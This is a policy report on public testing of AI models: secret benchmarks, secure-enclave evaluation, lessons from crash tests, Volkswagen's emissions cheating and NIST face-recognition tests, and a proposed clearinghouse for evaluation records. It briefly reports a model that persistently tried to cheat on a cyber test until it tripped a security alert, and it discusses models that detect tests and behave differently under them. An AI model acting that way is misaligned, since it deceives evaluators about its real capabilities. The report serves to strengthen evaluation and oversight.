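No-retention agreements are the easiest to use. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps two secret sets of 120 tasks for its ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It sends one "semi-private" set to companies' servers and keeps the other fully private. It requires the companies to retain no data but acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, so it also relies on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A public body could add inspections and penalties, though neither would reliably reveal an accidental copy in a log.

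Running the model on government machines protects the test items much better, but it also makes those machines a target for anyone who wants to steal a frontier model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. A secure government site may still be the only acceptable place for classified weapons tests, and CAISI's agreements already provide for this.

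The newest option uses a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe a test in which the developer never sees the items and the tester never sees the weights:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. Its chips encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each party checks that this matches the software it agreed to.
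3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the items, both encrypted.
4. Both parties approve the code for the test. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial of this method, which Anthropic and UK AISI ran in 2024 using PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined. They used public stand-ins, the old GPT-2 model and a biology dataset. Once the model and data were in place, the test took under two hours. In 2026 the non-profit AVERI used the method to test a closed commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unused prompts from AILuminate. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports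 that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

The pilot shows that the method works, but it does not yet show that a suspicious tester should rely on it. AVERI could not inspect all the code because Gemini's software included proprietary parts. An enclave's protection also assumes that the cloud company won't conspire with the chip maker against a user. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and owned the model, and its services signed and verified the enclave's certificate. A public body could ask for an independent cloud and verifier. It would also need to scale the method up, since the pilot used a small model on a machine with one graphics processor, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or OpenMined, say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

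In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on methods for testing AI systems while keeping the models, data or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards and best practices, but it does not name any developer or benchmark that will use the methods. For now, a public body would probably have to rely on no-retention agreements to test most closed models, and run its most sensitive test items only on government machines.

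### Checking items that nobody can see

If a benchmark is secret, outsiders can't find its faulty items. Suppose 20 of 200 hacking tasks are impossible because of a setup error. A model that can do every solvable task then scores only 90%, so a government that set its danger threshold at 95% will never see a model reach it. Even good testers make such errors. One of UK AISI's cyber tests was accidentally impossible, and the model taking it tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

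Public records make errors easier to find. SWE-bench's website hosts logs of the runs behind its leaderboard, so when users discovered a loophole in the test, others could check how much it had affected the results. CAISI suggests that testers who want to keep a set of tasks secret could share data on a representative subset.

A public body could do this by publishing a random tenth of its pool. If outsiders checked 1,200 of 12,000 items and found 36 faulty ones, the fault rate in the whole pool would probably be between 2% and 4%. The sample has to be random, because a tester that chose the items would be tempted to choose its best. The published items would also help detect leaks. If a model scores 75% on them and 60% on secret items from the same pool, its developer has probably trained on the published ones, and the lower score is the better measure of the model's performance.

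Releasing only some items won't expose most of the individual faults, so auditors from outside the testing body should check the secret items too. They would need to sign confidentiality agreements, have no ties to the developers and, for weapons items, hold security clearances. Another country's institute could do this. The auditors should be free to publish how many faults they found and whether the testing body fixed them. Each auditor could leak items, but a few auditors are a much smaller risk than 40 runs a year through developers' servers.

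The tester can publish the rest after retiring a version. ARC Prize similarly planned to make the private test games from a preview competition public once submissions had closed. Late release lets outsiders recheck old scores, although governments and buyers may have acted on them by then. The tester would have to hold back any items it still needs to link old scores to new ones. It could never release detailed questions about making weapons, so the auditors would be the only outside check on those.

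## What do public test programmes for cars, engines and face recognition show?

Governments have tested commercial products for decades, and three cases are especially relevant to AI. US officials have crash-tested new cars for consumers since 1979, long enough for researchers to check whether cars with good scores save lives. Official emissions tests failed for years to catch cheating by Volkswagen, whose diesel cars could detect when they were in a laboratory. NIST runs face recognition software on photographs that the software's developers have never seen, and was doing so long before it launched AITE.

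### Crash tests and star ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, runs the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). In the frontal test, a car hits a solid barrier at 35 mph with dummies in its front seats. In the side tests, a moving barrier strikes one car and another car slides into a pole. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and other body parts. NHTSA uses these readings to estimate the risk of injury, which it converts into a rating of one to five stars. It also rates how easily each model rolls over. The stars are only consumer information, so a car with two stars can be sold if it meets the separate legal minimum.

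NHTSA mostly tests models that it expects to sell well or that have new structures or safety equipment. It buys the cars from dealers and says it is a common misperception that manufacturers supply them. NHTSA estimates that the models on its 2024 list represented about 86% of new vehicles. A manufacturer that improves a car halfway through the year can ask for an extra test, according to Calspan's *You’ve got a 4-star safety rating, now what?* NHTSA publishes its procedures and test reports as well as the star ratings.

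Euro NCAP, the European equivalent, lets manufacturers pay for tests of their own cars. Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says that they follow the same procedure as its member organisations, which each sponsor at least one assessment a year. RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?* says that Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously from dealers, or visits the factory if a model is not yet on sale. Manufacturers therefore don't control which individual car Euro NCAP crashes, and it is hard for them to supply a specially strengthened one. But they can choose which models to put forward, so the published ratings are not a random sample of the market.

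American insurers fund a third tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Insurers pay for crashes, so they gain from tests that make crashes less harmful. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes IIHS as a model for AI and credits its influence partly to this independent income. When manufacturers advertised their 1972 cars as safer, IIHS tested them and found they cost more to repair than the previous year's. Frazier suggests AI insurers could fund a similar body, "should such an insurance market form".

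### Do the ratings predict who survives?

Congress asked NHTSA in the early 1990s whether crash scores from its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) predicted deaths on real roads. Raw death rates couldn't answer this, because some cars attract reckless drivers. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was driving badly. Kahane found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NCAP had tested both models or close equivalents. After adjusting for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, a driver in a car with a good score was 20–25% less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score.

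In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g on the driver dummy's chest in its NCAP test and the other had recorded 56 g or less. From weight, age and sex alone, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths in the high-force cars and 77.6 in the others. The actual numbers were 80 and 74, which gives a reduction in risk of

$$1 - \frac{74/80}{77.6/68.2} \approx 0.19$$

The 56 g dividing line gave the largest reduction for a sample of about that size, so 19% is probably a little too high. But other dividing lines also gave significant reductions, as did the measurements from the dummy's head and legs.

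*Highway Safety*, a 1995 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, also found a significant relationship between predicted injuries and death rates. But it questioned whether NCAP's results were consistent enough for buyers to rely on, and noted that they applied only to frontal collisions.

Later European evidence looks similar. Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30% safer in severe car-to-car crashes than cars with two stars or no rating, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues used Swedish records of about 200,000 two-car crashes and found that the risk of death was 40% (±16 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. They also found that risk had fallen steeply in newer designs, so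 some of that gap may reflect the age of the cars. For IIHS's older frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, though the trend was not significant in every group.

Crash scores therefore measure something that matters in real crashes. It is much less clear how many lives the ratings have saved. Belted drivers' risk of dying in head-on collisions fell by 20–25% between the 1979 and 1991 models, while NCAP scores improved. Cars would have become somewhat safer without NCAP, and Kahane declined to say how much of the fall it had caused.

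### When nearly every car gets four or five stars

Fewer than 30% of 1979 car models would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). By 2007 the figure was 98%. That improvement took almost thirty years, whereas leading AI models can saturate a benchmark within months.

NHTSA responded by making the test harder. It kept the frontal crash at 35 mph but changed the dummies and injury limits, and added the pole test and an overall score. The new ratings began with 2011 models, a year later than planned. *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010) reported that only two of the first 33 models earned five stars overall, while 28 earned four. No model's frontal or side score rose, and many fell. A buyer comparing a five-star 2010 car with a four-star 2011 car could easily have picked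 the less safe one.

The harder test didn't distinguish between cars for long. *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (Kulisch, 2019) reported that 98% of tested vehicles were again getting four or five stars.

In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add a pedestrian protection test and four more driver-assistance features, starting with 2026 models. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, asked for a delay of at least a year, and NHTSA agreed (*New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice*, 2025). The manufacturers had a reasonable case, because NHTSA hadn't yet published its procedure for the pedestrian test. But by December the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) was complaining that NCAP was too slow. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* was blunter, calling the star ratings "a mere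 participation trophy".

NHTSA released its first pedestrian test results in September 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers as having passed. Manufacturers declare their own results to get credit for this test or for driver-assistance features, which is a weaker check than buying a car from a dealer and crashing it. NHTSA's website does, however, distinguish a fail from a result that is pending or that the manufacturer didn't submit.

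NHTSA uses ticks instead of stars for driver assistance features, and it argues that the ticks have worked. About 6% of vehicles met its standard for forward collision warning in 2011, and 92% did in 2023. For automatic braking before a crash, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% of 2023 models. The ticks don't account for all of the rise in automatic braking, because twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to make it standard.

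In 2026 NHTSA also proposed dropping a rollover manoeuvre and a side airbag test because it believes the tests have achieved their safety goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*.

Euro NCAP has also raised its standards, and describes its 2026 rules as the largest revision since 2009 (Euro NCAP, 2025). Two cars had earned five stars by July (Euro NCAP, *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). In September, Euro NCAP (2026) gave five stars to three of four newly tested cars, and to the fourth when fitted with an optional safety pack. Perhaps manufacturers had designed these cars for the new rules, or put their best models forward first. Either way, the harder test may not distinguish between new cars for long.

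### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test for crashes in which only the front corner of a car hits something, such as a tree. The car travels at 40 mph and a quarter of its width strikes a rigid barrier, so the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. IIHS tested only the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger.

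Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating afterwards. IIHS then ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. Its structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver side, and its door opened.

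Visual inspection didn't reliably reveal the problem. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical with its bumper covers off but would have earned only a marginal rating on the passenger's side. IIHS thinks the manufacturer probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which couldn't be seen from outside.

IIHS also ran its older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of these SUVs. Both, including the RAV4, did well. According to IIHS, this is because countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides for it.

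IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars sooner, so this wasn't cheating. Drivers seem to have benefited. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that a driver in a good-rated vehicle was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a poor-rated vehicle. For an acceptable rating, the figure was 11%. Federal records don't identify corner crashes, so IIHS had to count all frontal crashes, and the effect on corner crashes is probably larger.

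*10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the first 13 cars earned a good rating after IIHS added a passenger-side rating. An AI tester could add a similar variation to its tests without waiting four years. If developers know that a refusal test uses single requests in English, the tester could occasionally run the same requests in Swahili or spread them over a long conversation, and publish the difference in results.

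### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

An official emissions test puts a car on rollers in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. In the United States, manufacturers did most of this testing themselves, on cars they had prepared, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of the tests. In Europe, manufacturers paid testing companies and could choose which country's authority would approve the car. Regulators published emissions results, but outsiders couldn't inspect the software that controlled the engine.

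Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the emissions test because the test was so repeatable. According to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

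Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit, hired them to measure diesel cars on American roads, and expected to find the cars clean. In 2013 the researchers put portable analysers in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. Their 2014 report gives these results for nitrogen oxides:

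| Car | Emissions on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally within the limit, except on a hilly route |

Both Volkswagens passed the standard test on rollers at a Californian government laboratory. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the portable equipment and showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit on most roads.

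Volkswagen still took more than a year to admit to the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. It first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found that the update had achieved little. Volkswagen made the admission in September 2015, only after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

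Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled US charges that their software had turned down pollution controls on the motorway. Money from that settlement helped West Virginia University develop portable equipment for measuring emissions. But approval for passenger cars still depended on the laboratory test.

After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars in ways it would not announce. The European Union had been working on a road test since 2011, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. At first, the test allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. For new types, this fell to 1.43 times in 2020. The EU also gave the European Commission power to check cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Later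 roadside measurements found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test, which is fairly good evidence that the road test worked, since the old laboratory limit alone had not achieved this.

The researchers could expose Volkswagen because anyone can obtain a car and measure its exhaust. An AI tester can partly copy this approach by sending unannounced test requests through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the official test. This would catch a developer that supplies a more cautious version for testing. It would be less useful against a model that behaves differently whenever requests are worded like a test.

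### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested commercial face recognition since 2000 and has accepted submissions continuously since 2017. Developers pay no fee and submit a compiled program that follows NIST's published interface. NIST first uses a small set of sample images to check that the program gives the same output on its machines as on the developer's. It then runs the program on its own computers, using photographs from government sources, such as police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings, that the developer never receives. NIST publishes each program's accuracy and speed under the developer's name. It also limits how often a developer can submit, which makes it harder to learn the test by trial and error.

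Each program either compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate, or searches a database for a match. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

In NIST's tests, the best program failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a large database in 2014, but only 0.2% by 2018. NIST attributed the improvement to neural networks, which were transforming image recognition generally. The test measured the improvement well, but there is little reason to think the test caused most of it.

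The best-known finding comes from a December 2019 study of demographic effects by NIST's Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, who tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. In comparisons of two photographs, many programs had their highest false positive rates for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and their lowest for Eastern Europeans, though some programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women generally had higher false positive rates than men. False negative rates varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

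A factor of ten matters a great deal in a large search. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, and police compare a photograph with 100,000 others. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 10\%$$

for the first group and about 63% for the second. Real search programs don't always work this way, and NIST found that some of the most accurate ones had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

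The 2019 figures describe programs that are now at least seven years old. NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which now covers hundreds of programs. NIST publishes demographic error rates for each one and adds new versions as they arrive. The differences between demographic groups depend heavily on the program, so a police force should look up the one it intends to buy instead of relying on a general claim that face recognition is or isn't biased.

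NIST could do the 2019 study because it held the images, along with details such as age, sex and country of birth, and could run every developer's software itself. It didn't need the developers' permission to study a new question. An AI testing body could do the same if it kept its old test items and the models' answers.

NIST's programme also has gaps. Developers choose what to submit, and may submit a prototype instead of the product on sale. In 2019 Amazon was selling face recognition to police but had not submitted its software, which ran in Amazon's cloud rather than as a program NIST could install. Most closed AI models also can't be installed by outside testers. NIST also doesn't test how people use the software. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition search using a grainy image from a shop camera. Low error rates on clear mugshots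 are weak evidence about the risk of such arrests.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

A crash rating stays useful for years because the manufacturer keeps building much the same car. When the car changes, testers can tie the rating to a production date. IIHS (2026) reported in October that the Nissan Kicks had earned an award after Nissan changed its rear seat belts, but the award covers only cars built after June 2026. Under a similar NHTSA rule for driver assistance, a manufacturer's declaration carries over to the next year only if no hardware or software change has affected performance. Such a rule would suit AI, but developers can change a model at any time, so a score would expire much sooner. Retesting a model is at least cheaper than repeating a crash test, which destroys a car.

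Harm is also harder to agree on for AI than for cars. Graders often can't agree on whether an AI answer is harmful at all. Carmakers and safety groups agree that a crushed chest is an injury, but they argue about which crashes to test. When NHTSA asked for comments on its 2008 changes, IIHS wanted a frontal crash into a pole and General Motors replied that it would achieve little.

Kahane could check NCAP scores against deaths because there were enough cases to study, 396 in all. A public body could try something similar for common misuse of AI, such as fraud, by comparing models' refusal scores with how often criminals use each model successfully. It would have to adjust for how many people use each model, much as Kahane adjusted for weight and age. There will be too few cases to check a biological weapons test this way, so that test will have to rest on expert judgement and uplift studies.

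The small overlap case also understates the danger of a gap in an AI test, because attackers look for whatever a developer has left unprotected, while drivers don't choose which corner of the car hits the tree.

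## What would a clearinghouse for evaluation results store?

IIHS limited the Nissan Kicks' award to cars built after June 2026, and that date was enough to identify which cars it covered. A record of an AI score needs much more detail, because the score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. Here is a possible evaluation record for Heron 2, an invented model, on a benchmark of 200 hacking tasks.

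| Field | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 2, 3 March version, on its developer's servers | Applying the score to a later or altered model |
| Safeguards | Off | Assuming that ordinary customers get the same help |
| Benchmark version | 2.1.0 | Comparing scores on different tasks |
| Test setup | Command line, standard Inspect agent, no internet | Crediting the model with the effect of better tools |
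| Attempts | One per task | Comparing a single try with the best of several |
| Computing budget | 2 million tokens per attempt | Mistaking a short test for a weak model |
| Grader | Program that checks for a password | Mistaking a new grader for a change in the model |
| Score | 24 of 200 (12%), 95% interval 8% to 17% | Treating a chance difference as real |
| Transcripts | All 200 | Accepting a pass that involved cheating |
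| Known faults | Three tasks are impossible | Mistaking broken tasks for hard ones |
| Evaluator | A university laboratory | Mistaking a developer's own result for an outside one |
| Access | Nine days before release, model's reasoning hidden | Reading too much into a rushed or restricted test |
| Funding and interests | Free computing credits from the developer | Overlooking a reason to be lenient |

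A model's name and version don't fully identify what the evaluator tested. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), companies that host the same model can give it materially different capabilities, for example by limiting how much text it can take in or by storing its weights less precisely. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the host and compare a few early results with published scores in case the host is running a degraded copy.

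The effect of the test setup is hard to correct for afterwards. Batzner and colleagues compared two agent programs, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Someone who knew only that Claude Code had helped one model might adjust the other model's score in the wrong direction.

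Known faults in a benchmark can distort some measures more than others. Princeton University researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service test, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When they used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

The record should also include the date of the test, because the right answer to a question can change. The international AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of asking who is prime minister of Canada. Under the guide, evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer. Batzner and colleagues' store has a field for this, but its "third party" label could cover both a laboratory funded by the developer and one that isn't, so the clearinghouse should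 record funding in a separate field.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose another evaluator tests the same version of Heron 2 on the same tasks, but allows ten attempts at each and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Evaluators call this measure pass@10. If every task has a 12% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, the expected score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 0.72$$

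A clearinghouse would need to store the number of attempts and the rule for counting success alongside each score. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who gives it one attempt would report 12%, one who gives it ten and counts any success would report 72%, and one who requires six successes in ten would report less than 0.1%. All three would be correct, but a reader who saw only the 12% and 72% might think that the developer had quietly released a far more dangerous model.

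Real tasks vary in difficulty. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving task $i$ in one attempt, the expected score over $n$ tasks with $k$ attempts each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If Heron 2 always solves the same 24 of 200 tasks and never solves the rest, its ten-attempt rate is still 12%. If it has a 50% chance on 40 tasks and a 2.5% chance on the other 160, its one-attempt rate is also 12%, but its ten-attempt rate is about 38%. A true one-attempt rate of 12% is compatible with any ten-attempt rate from 12% to 72%, so nobody can convert one into the other using the average alone. If the model can also see its earlier failures, the ten attempts are in effect one long attempt, and the score could exceed 72%.

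The best solution is to store the result of every attempt. If a model solved a task in $c$ of $n$ attempts, a reader can estimate its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, for any $k$ up to $n$:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model succeeds in two of ten attempts, one attempt picked at random has a 20% chance of being a success, and five picked at random have a 78% chance of including at least one. Readers can use these figures to compare the result with those of evaluators who allowed fewer attempts.

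Whether the one-attempt or ten-attempt score matters more depends on the danger. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and can try again, so the ten-attempt score is more relevant. Someone who gets ten different recipes for a nerve agent may have no safe way to find out which one works, so the one-attempt score better reflects the risk.

The computing budget needs a separate field because ten attempts of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 20 million, but may well produce a different score.

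### Borrowing from existing formats

A public clearinghouse could base its records on Inspect logs, which already contain the task, model, software versions and settings, along with the scores and a trace of the model's work on each item. These logs are a good record of what happened during a test, but they are less useful for explaining which danger the test was about or who paid for it.

Batzner and colleagues' store, which the EvalEval research coalition hosts, uses a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them in. The team wrote programs that convert logs from Inspect and two other testing tools into this format, so contributors don't have to retype anything. Few fields are compulsory, because stricter requirements would have excluded most existing results. The schema has no main field for whether safeguards were on or what access the evaluator had. Contributors can put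 these details in an additional-details section, but readers can't easily search or compare them there.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers much of what a log leaves out. It is a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, written after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 questions, some of them alternatives that depend on whether people or an AI model did the grading. Among other things, a developer should report which results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, how well people do on the same test, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report on a bad test could score well.

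NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, applies to more subjects but is voluntary. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and describe transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides draft NIST templates for documentation more generally.

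The EvalEval schema is probably the best starting point, because software can already read and check it. A public body could add STREAM's questions about the threat and human performance, and main fields for safeguards, access and funding. It could accept incomplete records of old results, clearly marked as such, and require every field for new tests it funds.

### What published results leave out

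A clearinghouse's records of most published scores would be very incomplete. Batzner and colleagues found that more than 98% of the results in their store don't identify the inference platform, the service that ran the model. A few large sources dominate that figure, so the researchers also gave each of the store's 31 source formats equal weight. With that weighting, only 27% of results include the platform and 23% include the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. But about 70% of the store's results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so these figures describe academic reporting better than developers' safety reports.

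McCaslin and colleagues write that developers' model reports "frequently omit basic methodological details". They cite reviews that found scores described as "above human average" without saying who the humans were, and results only for models with safeguards already in place. When a model scores badly, readers often can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the developer didn't try hard enough to elicit it. These criticisms date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer reports may be better. Governments may already have some of the missing details, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details with national institutes.

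*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates 12 developers' safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so developers could improve a lot just by copying each other. The study rates written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

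All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable threshold. Readers of such a framework would have little idea what the developer should do if Heron 2 scored 72%. Some developers had also weakened their commitments without publishing a log of the changes. A clearinghouse could keep a dated copy of every framework and link each result to the threshold in force at the time. This would take few resources and make it much harder for a developer to change a threshold unnoticed after seeing a score.

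### Summary scores or full transcripts

A summary score is small, easy to search and fairly safe to share, but it can hide errors that are obvious in the transcripts. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford test suite, on three older models and compared each answer's score with the official one. One of the models, Pythia-6.9B, had an official score of zero on a reasoning test. It had produced text, but every answer began with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop, so the grader received blanks. In the rerun, the answers reached the grader and earned low but non-zero scores. Someone with only the official average would have concluded that the model couldn't do any of the tasks.

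Stored answers can also save money, because anyone who only wants to regrade them can avoid rerunning the models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to repeat every test in their store would cost about $221,000 (middle estimate) or $368,000 (high estimate), excluding the extra expense of testing agents.

For agents, readers need the log of the run as well as the final answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a full log into inputs (the instructions, tools and starting conditions), execution (the model's reasoning, actions and errors) and outputs (including the reason the run stopped). Missing context is the most common obstacle to analysing logs, according to the paper. The International Network also recommends keeping the grader's log when the grader is an AI model, so that others can see why it passed or failed an answer.

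Nobody will read all the stored logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that hit a limit and at successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may involve a shortcut. Readers can find these runs quickly if each record lists the number of steps and the reason for stopping.

The main arguments against storing transcripts are that they may contain working attacks and that a large central collection would attract thieves. As a compromise, the evaluator could keep the transcripts while the clearinghouse stores a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone edits it. Batzner and colleagues' schema already has a field for one. A checksum can show that a file is unaltered, but it can't recover a file the evaluator has deleted. The clearinghouse should therefore keep its own copy of the transcripts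 for any result that a government uses to make a decision, regardless of who is allowed to read them.

### Results only, or the test items too

Two evaluators can follow the same instructions and still use different test items. This happened in another part of Batzner and colleagues' HELM comparison, a test of whether two listings describe the same product. The official test and the rerun each had 1,000 items, numbered identically, but they shared no items. An update to a common data-processing program had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. A record of only the item numbers would not have shown the difference.

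Storing the test items would prevent this error, but a secret benchmark could then also leak from the clearinghouse. Transcripts usually contain the items, so a clearinghouse that keeps full transcripts usually holds test material too.

Batzner and colleagues' schema includes a fingerprint calculated from each question and its correct answer. Two evaluators can compare fingerprints to check whether they used the same items. This is safe enough for a public test but risky for a secret multiple-choice one. A developer whose servers had processed the question could calculate the fingerprint for each of the four possible answers and see which one matched. The tester can prevent this by adding a secret number to the calculation and sharing it only with evaluators who need to compare items.

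For tests on weapons, the AAIMES Network guide suggests sharing a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples, instead of the real questions. Readers can then judge the method, but they have to trust the evaluators about the questions themselves.

### Failed, abandoned and null tests

Low scores are worth storing. If a model fails every task in March and its successor solves a third of them in September, the March result shows roughly when the ability appeared. A clearinghouse that accepted only striking results from hacking tests would make models look more dangerous than they are, while one that relied on developers' press offices for results might make them look safer.

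Abandoned tests can also be informative, so the record should include why each test was abandoned. An evaluator might stop because the software broke, which reveals little about the model, or because the developer withdrew access after two days, which other evaluators would want to know.

It is less obvious how a clearinghouse should handle trial runs. Evaluators try different instructions and settings to get the best from a model, and most of these runs interest no one else. But publishing only the best run inflates the score, as it does when a developer publishes the best of 27 model variants. If an evaluator tries 20 settings on the same 50 tasks, and each setting has a true success rate of 12% with independent chance errors, the best score will average about 21%.

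To avoid this, the International Network tells evaluators to tune their settings on some items and report results on others. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that leaves 40 to 60 for the published score. With 50 tasks, a result of 12% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%, so a public body that split its items this way would need a much larger benchmark, or else a smaller share for tuning. The network says the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage.

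The guidance also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, and keeping a list of the settings the evaluator rejected. A clearinghouse could require a record of every final run, whatever the score, and only a short summary of the debugging and development runs. Evaluators could still hide a final run by labelling it as debugging or development, unless they had registered the test in advance.

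### Correcting and linking records

Under Batzner and colleagues' rules, nobody may edit a record once the store has accepted it, because other people may already have used it in their research. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the two link to each other. If the original result came from faulty data, it stays in the store with a retraction notice and a reason.

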